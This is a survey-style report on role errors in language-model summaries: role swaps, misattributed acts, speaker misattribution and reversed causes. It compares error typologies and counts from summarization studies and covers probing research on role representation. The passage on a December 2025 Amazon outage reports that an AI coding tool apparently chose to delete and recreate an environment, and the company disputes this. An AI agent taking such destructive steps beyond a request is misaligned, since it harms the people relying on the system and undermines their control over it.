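# Errors in who did what when language models retell events

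## What counts as a who-did-what error

Language models now write many of the accounts that people read instead of the original, such as meeting minutes, digests of long reports, and notes on overnight computer failures. The source is the text or log that describes the events, and the retelling is the model's account of it. A retelling contains a who-did-what error when it gives somebody the wrong role in the events, which can happen even if every name and figure is correct. The model credits an act or a statement to the wrong party, swaps the doer with the one acted on, or turns an effect into a cause.

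In an invented incident, Ruiz, the night operator, warned Hale, a contractor, that a clean-up script pointed at the live database. Hale ran the script anyway, and it deleted 1,200 records before a monitoring program cut the connection.

Those two sentences describe four events. Each can be recorded in five slots: the act, the actor who performed it, the target it was done to, the speaker if anyone said something, and the cause.

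| Act | Actor | Target | Speaker | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| warned | Ruiz | Hale | Ruiz | not stated |
| ran | Hale | the script | none | not stated |
| deleted | the script | 1,200 records | none | Hale ran the script |
| cut | the monitoring program | the connection | none | not stated |

Linguists call the first two roles "agent" and "patient". This report uses plainer words so that "agent" can refer to AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by itself. For the last cell, the source gives only the order of events, though most readers will assume, probably correctly, that the deletions triggered the monitoring program.

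Each kind of error damages the record in its own way:

| Kind of error | Faulty retelling | What changes in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Role swap | Hale warned Ruiz about the script. | Actor and target trade places |
| Misattributed act | Ruiz ran the script. | Actor: Ruiz instead of Hale |
| Speaker misattribution | The monitoring program warned Hale about the script. | Speaker: the program instead of Ruiz |
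| Reversed cause | The monitoring program cut the connection, and that destroyed 1,200 records. | Cause: the remedy becomes the source of the harm |
| Missing actor | The script was run. | Actor: empty |
| Entity error | Hale ran a backup script. | Target: a wrong thing |
| Number error | The script deleted 12,000 records. | Target: the right thing in the wrong amount |

The first four rows are who-did-what errors. A missing actor counts separately, because nothing in the sentence is false.

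An error counts as a misattributed act only if the wrongly credited party appears in the source; otherwise it is an entity error. "Ramos ran the script" is an entity error if the source never mentions Ramos, and searching the source for the name will reveal it. "Ruiz ran the script" is a misattributed act if the source mentions Ruiz but someone else ran the script. Searching for the name won't reveal this error. Warnings, orders and approvals are also borderline cases because the speaker is the actor. If the two parties trade places, the error is a role swap. If the words are only credited to someone else, it is a speaker misattribution, as in "Ruiz approved the run" when someone else approved it.

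A change of word order is harmless by itself. "Hale got a warning from Ruiz" puts Hale first, but Ruiz is still the one who gave the warning. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) asked models to turn bare facts into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian. Czech and Slovak mark roles largely with case endings, so a subject can correctly follow its object. The LLM judge (a language model that looks for errors in another model's text) was therefore told to use the label "reverse" only where the meaning is reversed. One small model's output was given this label because the input had Ferdinand d'Este as the voice of a character called Rákosníček, and the output made Rákosníček the voice of Ferdinand d'Este. The judge was also told to treat a reversal as a serious fault and score it 2 out of 5, while a sentence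 with a single wrong object and no other fault gets 4.

### Retelling from a source and retelling from training

A language model writes a retelling one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its context, the text it processes at once, contains the source, the request and whatever the model has written so far. From this the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. No step fills in an event record. At the start of a sentence about the warning, "Ruiz" and "Hale" are both plausible first words because both names appear in the source and both are grammatical. Which one is right depends only on who warned whom. An early error can also lead to another. Once the retelling reads "Hale warned", "Ruiz" is the natural next name, so one wrong choice can swap both roles.

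Suppose someone asks the same model about a famous accident without supplying a report. The cycle is the same, but the names and roles now have to come from the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A mistake here is about the world, and a reader has to consult other accounts of the accident to find it. When a model makes a who-did-what error in a retelling, the right answer is in the context, and a reader can check it there.

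A model can state a true fact that contradicts its source. Kochelka and colleagues deliberately altered some facts in their inputs, such as dating the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, and Llama 4 Scout wrote the true year, 1620. Across nine models, the altered facts lowered average scores by only about 0.05 points on a five-point scale of faithfulness, the degree to which a text states only what its source supports.

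### Where published typologies put these errors

Several later projects have borrowed their error labels from *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021), which collected human judgements on 2,250 machine-written news summaries. Three crowd workers read each summary, judged whether each sentence was factual, and chose from seven categories of error if it was not. The scheme starts from frame semantics, a linguistic theory that describes an event as a predicate with a list of participants, some essential and some, such as time and place, additional. This description is close to the record above, so the faulty retellings are fairly easy to place in the scheme's categories.

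| FRANK category | What it covers | What falls there |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate error | The act itself is wrong | None of the seven kinds; "Hale edited the script" would |
| Entity error | A main participant, or an attribute of one, is wrong | Role swap, misattributed act, speaker misattribution, entity error, a wrong count of records |
| Circumstance error | Time, place, manner or the like is wrong | A number error in a date or time |
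| Coreference error | A pronoun or other reference points to the wrong party, or to nobody | A misattributed act that hangs on a "he" or "they" |
| Discourse link error | The order or causal link between statements is wrong | Reversed cause |
| Out of article error | The source does not contain the information | An entity error with a name or thing from outside |
| Grammatical error | The sentence is too broken to mean anything | None |

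A missing actor has no row at all, since the scheme marks false or uncheckable statements and leaves omissions alone.

The entity category covers two kinds of error. Pagnoni and colleagues include role swaps in it, which they describe as "directionality errors where the elements are interchanged", but their example is a substitution: the source reports that the US drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine, and the summary has a COVID-19 vaccine instead. When a study reports its share of entity errors, that figure combines both kinds, and readers can't separate them from the total alone. *Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2024), which uses the same categories to train a fact-checking model, explains that an entity error typically occurs when a summary "swaps entities", which could also mean either exchanging two participants or replacing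 one of them.

The label for a reversed cause can depend on phrasing. "The program cut the connection, and that destroyed the records" is a faulty link between two statements. "The program destroyed the records by cutting the connection" makes the wrong party the subject of the verb, and an annotator could fairly call it an entity error. FRANK's annotators sometimes disagreed in a similar way. When two chose the link category and the third disagreed, the third sometimes chose predicate or entity error, though link errors were too few to support much analysis. The annotators' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.58 on whether a sentence was factual and 0.39 on the category of error. The second figure covers only sentences that all three had marked as wrong.

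*InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) puts some misattributed acts in yet another category, coreference error, along with swapped pronouns. The paper uses FRANK's categories, except grammar, to insert errors into true statements. One method takes two related sentences and attributes the acts in both to a single subject. Applied to the incident, it would produce "Ruiz warned about the script and ran it anyway".

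Attempts to align the schemes have made their treatment of role swaps worse. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, pooled nine sets of annotated summaries and sorted the errors in four of them into "intrinsic" (mixing up the source's own content) and "extrinsic" (adding content from outside it). They classed FRANK's entity errors as extrinsic, which is wrong for role swaps because a role swap adds nothing from outside the source. When they inspected the data, they found that FRANK's entity errors could be of either type and that FRANK was the least accurate of the four to convert, and they left it out when comparing how well detectors catch each type. They also dropped discourse errors, the category where reversed causes fit most naturally, because these errors were uncommon and absent from most of the data.

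Research on summarizing conversations has its own labels for these errors. *CONFIT* (Tang, Nair and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Mohit asked Darlene about the test" becoming "Darlene asked Mohit about the test", and calls this complete role swap a "wrong reference error", a category that also includes pronouns with the wrong antecedent. *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization* (2022) has a "subject object error" that covers participants whom the summary replaces, adds or leaves out, so the label doesn't distinguish a missing actor from a misattributed act. The most useful compromise is in *Annotating and Detecting Fine-grained Factual Errors for Dialogue Summarization* (2023), which keeps most of FRANK's categories and adds a second label for whether the wrong words occur in the source. An entity error whose words all occur in the source may well be a who-did-what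 error, though it may also name the wrong thing, taken from elsewhere in the conversation.

Two recent schemes do better at separating who-did-what errors from other errors. Kochelka and colleagues count reversed relations separately from wrong relations and wrong entities. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), a study of summaries of chats between a person and an AI assistant, has a separate category for speaker misattribution. In its example, the person calls a recipe yummy and the summary attributes the remark to the assistant. It also has a category for "wrong linking", where the summary joins the wrong items, so that "roasted beets and potato salad" becomes roasted potato and beet salad. This error mixes up attributes but doesn't change any participant's role.

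### Hard cases

Suppose Hale's manager had ordered Hale to run the script, and Hale ran it because of that order. The order and the run are separate events. "The manager ran the script" is a misattributed act. "The manager had someone run the script" and "Hale ran the script" are both true, but the first omits Hale and the second omits the order.

W3C, the web standards body, met the same problem in PROV, its data model for recording where things came from and who was involved in producing them. In PROV, delegation means that one party carries out an activity on behalf of another, which "retains some responsibility for the outcome", and the model can record both parties. W3C's example is a student who publishes a web page about an academic department. It may not matter which student it was, but it may matter a good deal that the department told the student to do it. The same rule works for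 retellings, where the actor is whoever carried out the act and the order is a separate event. The actor slot does not record who deserves the blame.

Software can also be the actor, and PROV counts running software among its agents. Few people would object to "Hale deleted 1,200 records" when Hale ran a script that deleted them, because a script is a fixed list of commands and starting it is more or less doing what is on the list. An AI agent, however, chooses its own steps. If a user asks an agent to fix a billing page and the agent wipes the database on the way, "the user wiped the database" misattributes the act, even though the wipe would not have happened without the request.

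Amazon and the Financial Times's sources disagree about what caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of the Financial Times report, which was based on four people familiar with the matter, engineers had let the company's AI coding tool, Kiro, make certain changes, and the tool opted to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The two accounts conflict less than they first seem to. The newspaper's sources say Kiro deleted the environment, while Amazon blames a role with the wrong permissions and doesn't say who or what did the deleting. Neither account supports the retelling "An engineer deleted the environment", and stating "Kiro caused the outage" as plain fact would settle a point that Amazon contests.

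Replacing a group with a person is riskier than replacing a person with a group. If the source names an employee and the retelling has "the company" instead, the sentence is vaguer but usually still true. Hale was a contractor, so even "the company" is doubtful in that case. If the source has only "the company deleted the records" and the model writes that the chief executive deleted them, it has specified which person acted when the source did not.

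Sometimes the source is ambiguous. For example, "Ruiz told Hale that he had left the script pointing at the live database" does not make clear who left it that way. A retelling that names Hale may be right, so it makes little sense to count it as a who-did-what error, which requires a source that makes clear who did what. The retelling is still unfaithful, because it claims more than the source supports. A safer retelling would keep the ambiguity or point it out.

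Ramnath and colleagues describe a related problem, viewpoint distortion, in which a summary presents something a speaker said as something that happened. In their example, an assistant writes that it is looking up a recipe, and the summary reports that the assistant began looking one up, although the chat doesn't show whether any search took place. They consider this acceptable when little is at stake but a real problem in, for example, a conversation between a bank and its client. It falls just outside the definition because no participant gets the wrong role, but the summary omits the speaker and reports a claim as an action. If an AI agent writes in its log that it ran the tests, the log supports only the statement that the agent reported running them.

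## How common these errors are beside wrong names and wrong numbers

Nobody seems to have published separate counts of who-did-what errors, wrong names and wrong numbers in the same texts. The closest figures come from chat summaries by models from around 2020, which got a person wrong one and a half to six times as often as a date, time or place. In summaries of longer meetings, the same models made both mistakes about equally often. The evidence on newer models covers either a single kind of role error or only a few texts.

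### Conversations

Much of the early evidence is based on SAMSum, a collection of about 16,000 short English chats that linguists invented for research. The average chat has 11 turns, and three-quarters of the chats have only two speakers. Each chat has one human-written summary, averaging about 23 words.

For *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues examined five summaries of each of 150 randomly chosen chats from this set, one written by a person and four by models. The models were BART, a much smaller forerunner of today's language models, and three variants with additions meant to help them follow a conversation. Two people checked every summary, and a third settled disagreements about whether it contained an error. Between 36% and 50% of each model's summaries had at least one factual error. About 17% of the human summaries did too,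 partly because of typos, which the models rarely made.

The models' most frequent mistake was a wrong subject or object. Wrong particulars, such as dates, times and places, came second. Wang and colleagues attribute this to information in a chat being spread over several speakers and turns, which makes it hard to work out who did what to whom. All three versions of BART with additions did worse than plain BART, including one given explicit information about which person each pronoun referred to.

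In one of the chats, a child called Freddie asks his grandmother, Winnie, whether she is coming to visit. Winnie, who calls herself "Nanna", replies that Nanna has broken her leg and that Freddie will have to visit her instead. One model wrote that Freddie wanted to visit Winnie, a role swap that reverses his request. Another wrote that "Winnie's Nanna" had broken her leg, an entity error that turns one person into two. The study's "subject object error" category is broad enough to cover both, so its top ranking doesn't prove that role swaps and misattributed acts outnumber wrong dates.

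In CONFIT, Tang and colleagues gave, for each type of error, the percentage of summaries that had at least one. They tested BART and two models of the same generation, Pegasus and T5, on 100 SAMSum chats and on 20 meetings from AMI, a corpus of recorded four-person meetings. Seven volunteers, some of whom co-wrote the paper, marked the errors without knowing which model had written which summary.

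| Texts | Error | BART | Pegasus | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chats | Wrong person | 37% | 25% | 46% |
| 100 chats | Wrong date, time or place | 14% | 16% | 8% |
| 100 chats | Wrong thing | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| 20 meetings | Wrong person | 35% | 35% | 50% |
| 20 meetings | Wrong date, time or place | 35% | 30% | 40% |
| 20 meetings | Wrong thing | 45% | 45% | 55% |

"Wrong person" here means CONFIT's "wrong reference error", which includes pronoun errors. It is the most common of these errors for every model in the chats. In the meetings, it is about as common as wrong dates, times and places, and wrong things are more common than either.

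With only 20 meetings, each summary accounts for five percentage points, so Pegasus's gap between people and dates is a difference of one summary. The rise in wrong dates, times and places from chats to meetings is harder to attribute to chance, because it is large and appears in all three models. Length probably explains much of it. The human-written summaries average 322 words in AMI and 23 in SAMSum. Almost any sentence about a chat names a person, but a 23-word summary has little room for dates. A meeting summary is long enough to include many names and dates.

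Another weakness of CONFIT is that it defines most errors as mismatches with the human-written summary, although the volunteers could also see the chat. Wang and colleagues objected to this definition because they had found errors in 17% of the human summaries they checked.

*TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) tested five large language models on longer conversations, using 50 broadcast interviews and 50 city council meetings of 800 to 1,200 words each. Professional linguists checked 3,966 summary sentences. When summarizing the main topics of the conversations, GPT-3.5-Turbo made an error in 8.8% of its sentences about interviews and 4.4% of those about meetings. The four other models, which were smaller and open, made errors in 13.7% to 29.1% of their sentences.

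TofuEval's "mis-referencing" category is close to misattribution of an act. It covers summaries that attach a property or event from the source to the wrong entity. This includes mistakes where nobody acts, as in the paper's example, where a model wrote that the current fleet was over budget when the overrun concerned its planned replacement. Wrong numbers can fall under a different category. One model's claim that three carmakers cut 300,000 jobs, instead of 100,000, is classed as a reasoning error.

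Ramnath and colleagues counted speaker misattribution separately. They had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, summarize 200 chats between a person and an AI assistant, and kept 192 after removing poor ones. Two in-house annotators checked each summary for each kind of error, and the researchers broke ties. Of the summaries, 24% had at least one error at the level of the whole dialogue, a group that includes speaker misattribution.

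At most 24% of the summaries, about 46 of 192, credited a remark to the wrong speaker. The true share is probably lower, because the 24% also counts turns in the wrong order and may count the viewpoint distortions that affected 20.8% of summaries. It evidently leaves out missed turns, which alone affected 29.7%. Ramnath and colleagues found most kinds of false content in roughly 15% to 30% of summaries each, so a share in the teens would be unsurprising.

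Even that would be a lot for such easy material, since these chats have two parties who take turns and every turn is labeled "Human" or "Assistant". The instructions may have caused some of the errors. They required Llama to write in the active voice and describe what the human and the assistant did, which discourages leaving out who acted but forces the model to name a speaker nearly every time.

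Speaker misattributions fell mostly in the middle of the summaries. But the researchers defined the middle of a five-sentence summary as three sentences and the beginning and end as one each, so randomly placed errors would usually fall in the middle too. Additions from outside the chat clustered at the end, which the size of the middle can't explain. There is no comparable figure for wrong numbers because the researchers had no category for numerical errors, such as when a summary changed the television series "Brooklyn 99" to "Brooklyn 90".

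### News, novels and medical reports

Pagnoni and colleagues found at least one factual error in 60% of 2,250 news summaries, all written by models from 2020 or earlier. Of the faulty summaries, 36% had an entity error, 27% had information from outside the article, 13% had a circumstance error, 10% had a coreference error and 3% had a discourse link error. These must be shares of the faulty summaries, since one model's entity error figure is 46% but only 26.5% of its summaries were faulty. Of all the summaries, roughly 22% had an entity error and 2% had a discourse link error.

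Both categories are too broad for the 36% and the 13% to measure role errors and number errors specifically. The link figure is the best available hint about reversed causes, but it is low partly because 1,000 of the summaries were single sentences with hardly any links. Among the models that wrote longer summaries, the figure ranged from 0% to 9% of faulty summaries.

The breakdown by model shows how the mix changes as models improve. The weakest model on the longer summaries, built on a 2015 design, made factual errors in about 75% of its summaries, and BART in about a quarter. Multiplied out, entity errors fell from about 34% of all summaries to 6%, while coreference errors fell only from 11% to 8%. Models stopped picking wrong participants much faster than they stopped writing "he" or "they" with the wrong antecedent or none. (The paper contains a mix-up of its own. Its main text gives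 23% faulty summaries to a model called BERTSum and 27% to BART, and its appendix has the two the other way round.)

Checking a summary of a novel takes a lot of work because somebody has to read the novel. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 people who had already read at least one of 26 recent novels. Five models summarized the books, GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims, and the readers judged whether each claim was faithful to the book. Claude 3 Opus had the smallest share of unfaithful claims, at 2.1%, and Mixtral, an open model, had the largest, at 11.5%.

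Kim and colleagues then sorted 205 unfaithful claims by subject. States of characters or relationships made up 38.6%, events 31.5%, and causes and effects 11.2%. The rest were general remarks about the book and claims about characters' inner lives. A claim could have several labels, but the shares add up to 100%, so they are presumably percentages of labels, not of claims. Unfaithful claims about events make up about 2% of all 3,158 claims, and those about causes and effects less than 1%.

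These categories record what a claim is about, and none of them is specific to roles. In the example of a false event, a mother confronts a woman over her daughter's manuscript. The reader objected that no such confrontation takes place, so the model invented the act. In the example of a false cause, a man becomes a suspect because the murders are meticulous, when the real reason is that he had been abusive. That cause is wrong, but the model hasn't reversed it. A who-did-what error could also be labeled a state. One claim with that label had a father pressing his son to join the family business, while in the book he bribes people to get his son his dream job.

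Medical summaries show how much the mix of errors depends on the text. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* deals with reports of mechanical thrombectomy, a procedure that removes a clot from a blocked artery after a stroke. The models hallucinated at rates of 23% to 25%. Of the hallucinations, 44.7% concerned which side the vessel was on and 30.7% which vessel the doctors had reopened. According to the researchers, such reports constantly repeat sides and vessel names, and the vessels have many possible names, so a model has many chances to combine them wrongly. These reports mention few people whose roles could be swapped, so a low count of role errors would be weak evidence that a model keeps roles straight.

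*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarization, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. This range is so wide that an overall rate means little unless readers know which texts, models and definitions were used. An overall rate also doesn't measure how often models get who did what wrong.

### Models from early 2026

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models of early 2026: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The models summarized Chinese novels, research papers, groups of news articles, recorded conference talks and EU legislation, but not chats or meetings. Human raters, who did not know who had written each summary, preferred the human one in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. They also rated the human summaries as more faithful.

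In a separate test, automatic checkers running on GPT-5.4 compared individual claims with the source alone. The models averaged between 0.72 and 0.80 on a scale where 1 means full support, and the human summaries between 0.69 and 0.85. If these scores are accurate, at least a fifth of the claims by current models lacked support. But the scores are probably too low, and they don't separate one kind of error from another.

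Only a small case study breaks errors down by type. Liu and colleagues asked each of the five models to write an abstract of the team's own unpublished paper and compared the abstracts with the paper. They found eight errors, with at least one in every abstract. GPT-5.4 wrote that Claude had come closest to the human summaries, followed by GPT, but the paper ranked GPT first and Claude second. This error closely resembles a role swap because it exchanges the two models' positions.

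Liu and colleagues list a second "finding inversion," by Gemini, that is debatable. Gemini wrote that when models judge their own summaries, they mainly inflate the scores for informativeness and faithfulness. Liu and colleagues say the inflation affects coherence and conciseness. But in their own results, averaged over the five models, scores shifted most on faithfulness, by 0.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.06 to 0.08 for the other three qualities. The extra points sometimes put a model ahead of the human writers, but only on coherence and conciseness. Gemini arguably got the size of the effect right but misreported the conclusion the paper drew from it.

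Three of the other errors were wrong names or terms, such as "FactCheck" for a tool called FaStFact. One was a wrong number, eight metrics instead of seven, and two were details with no basis in the paper, one of them a range of figures. With only one or two inversions as well, there are far too few errors to rank inversions, wrong names and wrong numbers by frequency. They do show that leading models of early 2026 still made all three kinds of mistake in texts of 100 to 200 words. Liu and colleagues also list causal reversals and shifted quantities among the subtle distortions that persist in model summaries, but they don't count either.

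### Why the figures do not line up

Side by side, the counts look more comparable than they are.

| Study | Texts | Unit of the figures | Closest to a who-did-what error | Closest to a number error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pagnoni and colleagues | News | Share of faulty summaries | Entity error, 36% | Circumstance error, 13% |
| Tang and colleagues, CONFIT | Chats | Share of all summaries | Wrong person, 25–46% | Date, time or place, 8–16% |
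| Tang and colleagues, CONFIT | Meetings | Share of all summaries | Wrong person, 35–50% | Date, time or place, 30–40% |
| Ramnath and colleagues | Chats with an AI assistant | Share of all summaries | Speaker misattribution, at most 24% | No category |
| Kim and colleagues | Novels | Share of labels on unfaithful claims | Event, 31.5%; cause or effect, 11.2% | No category |
| Liu and colleagues | One research paper | Number of errors, out of eight | Inverted finding, 2 | Wrong number, 1 |

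An error rate can double depending on whether it counts sentences or whole summaries. In TofuEval, the models made errors in 17.5% of sentences about the main topics of interviews, but 37.2% of the summaries contained at least one error. If a model gets each sentence wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, a summary of *n* sentences contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The TofuEval summaries average about 2.7 sentences, for which the formula predicts roughly 40%, close to the 37.2% that linguists found. Longer summaries would therefore look much worse even if the error rate per sentence stayed the same. At 5% per sentence, about 19% of four-sentence summaries would contain an error, compared with about 54% of fifteen-sentence summaries.

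Counting by sentence instead of by summary also lowers the upper bound in Ramnath and colleagues' data. Their 192 summaries contain 835 sentences, and a speaker misattribution typically affects one sentence. If at most 24% of the summaries contain such an error, then at most about 5.5% of the sentences do.

The number of speakers also affects how many errors appear. If a model loses track of who made a remark and guesses, it will be right half the time with two speakers but only a quarter of the time with four. The same number of lapses therefore produces one and a half times as many visible errors in a four-person meeting as in a two-person chat. A model that does well on conversations with one user may be losing track more often than its error rate suggests.

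### Totals against rates

A total can mislead even when it covers the same texts and the categories are separate. In an invented test, a model summarizes a batch of incident reports, and checkers count every place where it could have made either kind of error. These places include actor-act pairs, each a statement that somebody or something did something, such as "Hale ran the script".

| What the checkers counted | Opportunities | Errors | Rate |
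|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-act pairs | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Numbers | 200 | 10 | 5% |

These summaries contain twice as many who-did-what errors as number errors, but a given number is two and a half times as likely to be wrong as a given statement of who did what. The totals are useful for deciding how to spend an hour of checking, since two-thirds of the errors are about who did what. Someone checking a single figure, or a single name beside a single act, needs the error rate instead.

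The total number of errors also depends on the texts, even when the rate does not. If the same model retold a batch of server logs with 200 actor-act pairs and 1,000 numbers, and its error rates stayed the same, it would make 4 role errors and 50 number errors. This may partly explain why wrong people are the dominant error in CONFIT's short chats but not in its long meetings, though nobody can tell without a count of the opportunities for each kind of error.

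### What a proper count would need

To count these errors properly, annotators would fill in the five slots, from act to cause, for each event in the source before seeing any summary. They would then do the same for the retelling and compare the two records. The slots that differ would determine the type of error, which might improve on the modest agreement that Pagnoni and colleagues got when they asked crowd workers to pick a category. Annotators would count role swaps, misattributed acts, speaker misattributions and reversed causes separately.

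A fair denominator for role swaps would include only sentences where the actor and target could plausibly trade places. "The script deleted 1,200 records" gives a model little chance to swap them, because records don't delete scripts. The model could still credit the deletion to the monitoring program. The denominator for misattributed acts would therefore include only acts for which the source has another plausible actor. Counting many sentences where an error is unlikely would make the model look better than it is.

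A study would have to report missing actors alongside errors. If it counted only false statements, a model could score better by writing "the script was run" wherever it might otherwise name the wrong actor, or by leaving out most of the figures in its source.

The sources should have several people, and preferably some software, doing things to one another. Witness interviews are promising because the speaker and the actor are usually different people. *Controlled Attribute-Specific Summarization of Interrogative Dialogues* (Bhardwaj, Arora and Akhtar, 2026) uses 376 testimonies about 149 crime-related events. In one of them, a witness describes a chef who scolds a delivery boy and a customer who tips him 400 dollars and later threatens to kill him. That account has several actors but only one sum of money, so the count would also need sources with many figures, such as budget meetings.

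The sample would also have to be large. In the invented test, 20 errors in 1,000 pairs are compatible with a true rate from about 1.3% to 3.1%, and 10 errors in 200 numbers are compatible with a true rate from about 2.7% to 9%, so even a difference between 2% and 5% is borderline. Estimating a 2% rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 pairs, and more if errors cluster, as they will when one wrong name at the start of a sentence leads to another error.

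## How a model reads actor and target from a sentence

Error counts do not show where a role goes wrong. It could happen as early as the reading of a single sentence, because English has no one marker for who acted. All of these sentences describe a warning between Ruiz and Hale:

| Sentence | Form | First name | Actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiz warned Hale. | Active | Ruiz | Ruiz |
| Hale was warned by Ruiz. | Passive | Hale | Ruiz |
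| It was Ruiz who warned Hale. | Cleft, stressing the actor | Ruiz | Ruiz |
| It was Hale who Ruiz warned. | Cleft, stressing the target | Hale | Ruiz |
| Hale warned Ruiz. | Active, roles swapped | Hale | Hale |

The rule "the first name is the actor" fails for passives such as "Hale was warned by Ruiz". It also fails for some clefts, which split a sentence in two to stress one participant. In "It was Hale who Ruiz warned", Hale comes first but Ruiz is the actor. Looking for "by" fixes the passive but not the cleft, which differs from "It was Hale who warned Ruiz" only in the order of the last two words. "By" can also mislead, since noon isn't the actor in "Hale was warned by noon". A reader has to combine the order of the names with the construction around them.

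In many sentences, such as "The script deleted 1,200 records", common sense is enough to tell who did what. Good tests of role reading therefore use what linguists call reversible sentences, in which either party could have done the same thing to the other.

### Hidden units, attention heads and cosine similarity

A model represents each token as a list of numbers, which it recomputes at each layer. Each place in the list is a hidden unit. The small version of GPT-2 (2019) has 12 layers of 768 hidden units, and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 (2023) has 32 layers of 4,096.

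Attention heads move information between words. For each word, a head assigns weights to the words it can draw on, then mixes their lists of numbers in those proportions to make the word's new list. When a head updates "warned" in "Ruiz warned Hale", it might give "Ruiz" a large weight and "Hale" a small one. After a few layers, each word's list also reflects the words around it.

To compare two sentences, researchers can take one list for each and compute the cosine similarity. They treat each list as an arrow and take the cosine of the angle between the two:

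cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and the bottom line multiplies the lengths of the arrows. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. The lists (3, 1) and (1, 3) score 6/10, or 0.6.

### Swapped roles look more alike than a passive

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, used this measure on 94 short reversible sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author". They wrote four variants of each and ran all the sentences through BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, a model with 8 billion parameters. For each sentence they took the hidden units at the final full stop or, in BERT, at a special marker that stands for the whole sentence.

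| Variant | Change from the original | Similarity rank in all four models | Similarity according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author saved the lawyer | Roles swapped | 1 | Low |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | Passive, same roles | 2 | High |
| The attorney rescued the writer | Synonyms, same roles | 3 | High |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | Synonyms, passive, roles swapped | 4 | Low |

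In every model, the sentence with actor and target swapped was closer to the original than the passive with the same meaning. The 117 human participants, who rated pairs from 1 to 100 and were not told to watch for roles, judged the passive to be closer. They rated the swapped sentence about as low as the variant that changed everything.

Vocabulary explains part of the models' ranking, since both variants that reuse the original words rank above the synonyms. It may also affect the main comparison, because a swapped sentence contains exactly the same words as the original, while the passive adds "was" and "by". Whatever the cause, a checker built on sentence similarity could rate a role swap as a closer match than a correct paraphrase.

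The models may still have represented the roles, because a few units out of thousands could carry them with little effect on the overall angle.

### Searching the parts of a model

In their second experiment, Denning and colleagues looked for such units with a classifier, a simple program that learns from labeled examples. It had to decide whether two sentences assigned the same roles or opposite ones. With only plain actives and passives, it could have succeeded using just word order and the word "by", since the roles match if the names come in opposite order and only one sentence has "by". The researchers therefore wrote sentences about giving, such as "The man gave the woman the milk", in 12 structures that included passives and several kinds of cleft. They wrote each structure once with the man as giver and once with the woman. Fifty such sets gave 1,200 sentences in total.

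The researchers trained the classifier on ten structures and tested it on pairs from the other two. They repeated this for all 66 ways of holding out two structures.

| What the classifier used | Accuracy (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|
| Hidden units, most layers | Below 60% |
| Hidden units, best layer (GPT-2, layer 5) | About 59% to 67% |
| Best attention head (BERT, layer 11, head 5) | 79% |

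Even the best hidden layer was unreliable. Its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which structures the researchers held out, and in nearly 35% of cases it was no better than guessing. It had probably learned patterns specific to certain structures.

BERT's attention heads did much better. The best one stayed between 78% and 80% however much the grammar of the two sentences differed. In this head, the verb gave more weight to the actor than to the target, and the target gave more weight to the actor than the actor gave to the target. Both patterns held in most of the structures. Several other heads also scored well, so the result doesn't depend on one head out of 144 scoring well by chance.

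As a human benchmark, Denning and colleagues used the 70.3% of participants who rated same-role pairs as more similar than opposite-role pairs. The other 30% did not necessarily misread the sentences, since they were asked to rate similarity, not to say who did what.

The attention result comes from BERT alone, because the method only works on heads that can draw on both earlier and later words. BERT fills in missing words instead of writing text from left to right, so the clearest evidence of role reading comes from the model least like those that write summaries. Denning and colleagues also left open whether the information in these heads affects which words a model predicts.

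All four models are small by current standards and date from 2018 to 2023. The researchers chose models trained only to predict words, without later training on instructions or human feedback, to test whether word prediction alone teaches a model roles. A linear classifier can also miss information that a model stores nonlinearly. Most importantly, the experiments measured representations, and a model whose hidden units barely separate two sentences may still answer a question about them correctly.

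### Other evidence from small models

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, found more role information in hidden units, though their test was easier. They trained four tiny models on Wikipedia text, froze their layers, and then trained a simple add-on to pick out the answers to questions such as "Who took a walk?" With the largest model, the add-on scored 44.7 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer. The score was 26.1 with an untrained model of the same size and 65.8 when they retrained the whole model.

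So word prediction had taught the models something about roles, but far from everything the task needed. The two studies are compatible because they tested the models differently. Griffiths and Musolesi used ordinary sentences, where common sense often reveals the actor, and they also asked about times and places. Denning and colleagues had removed the clues from common sense.

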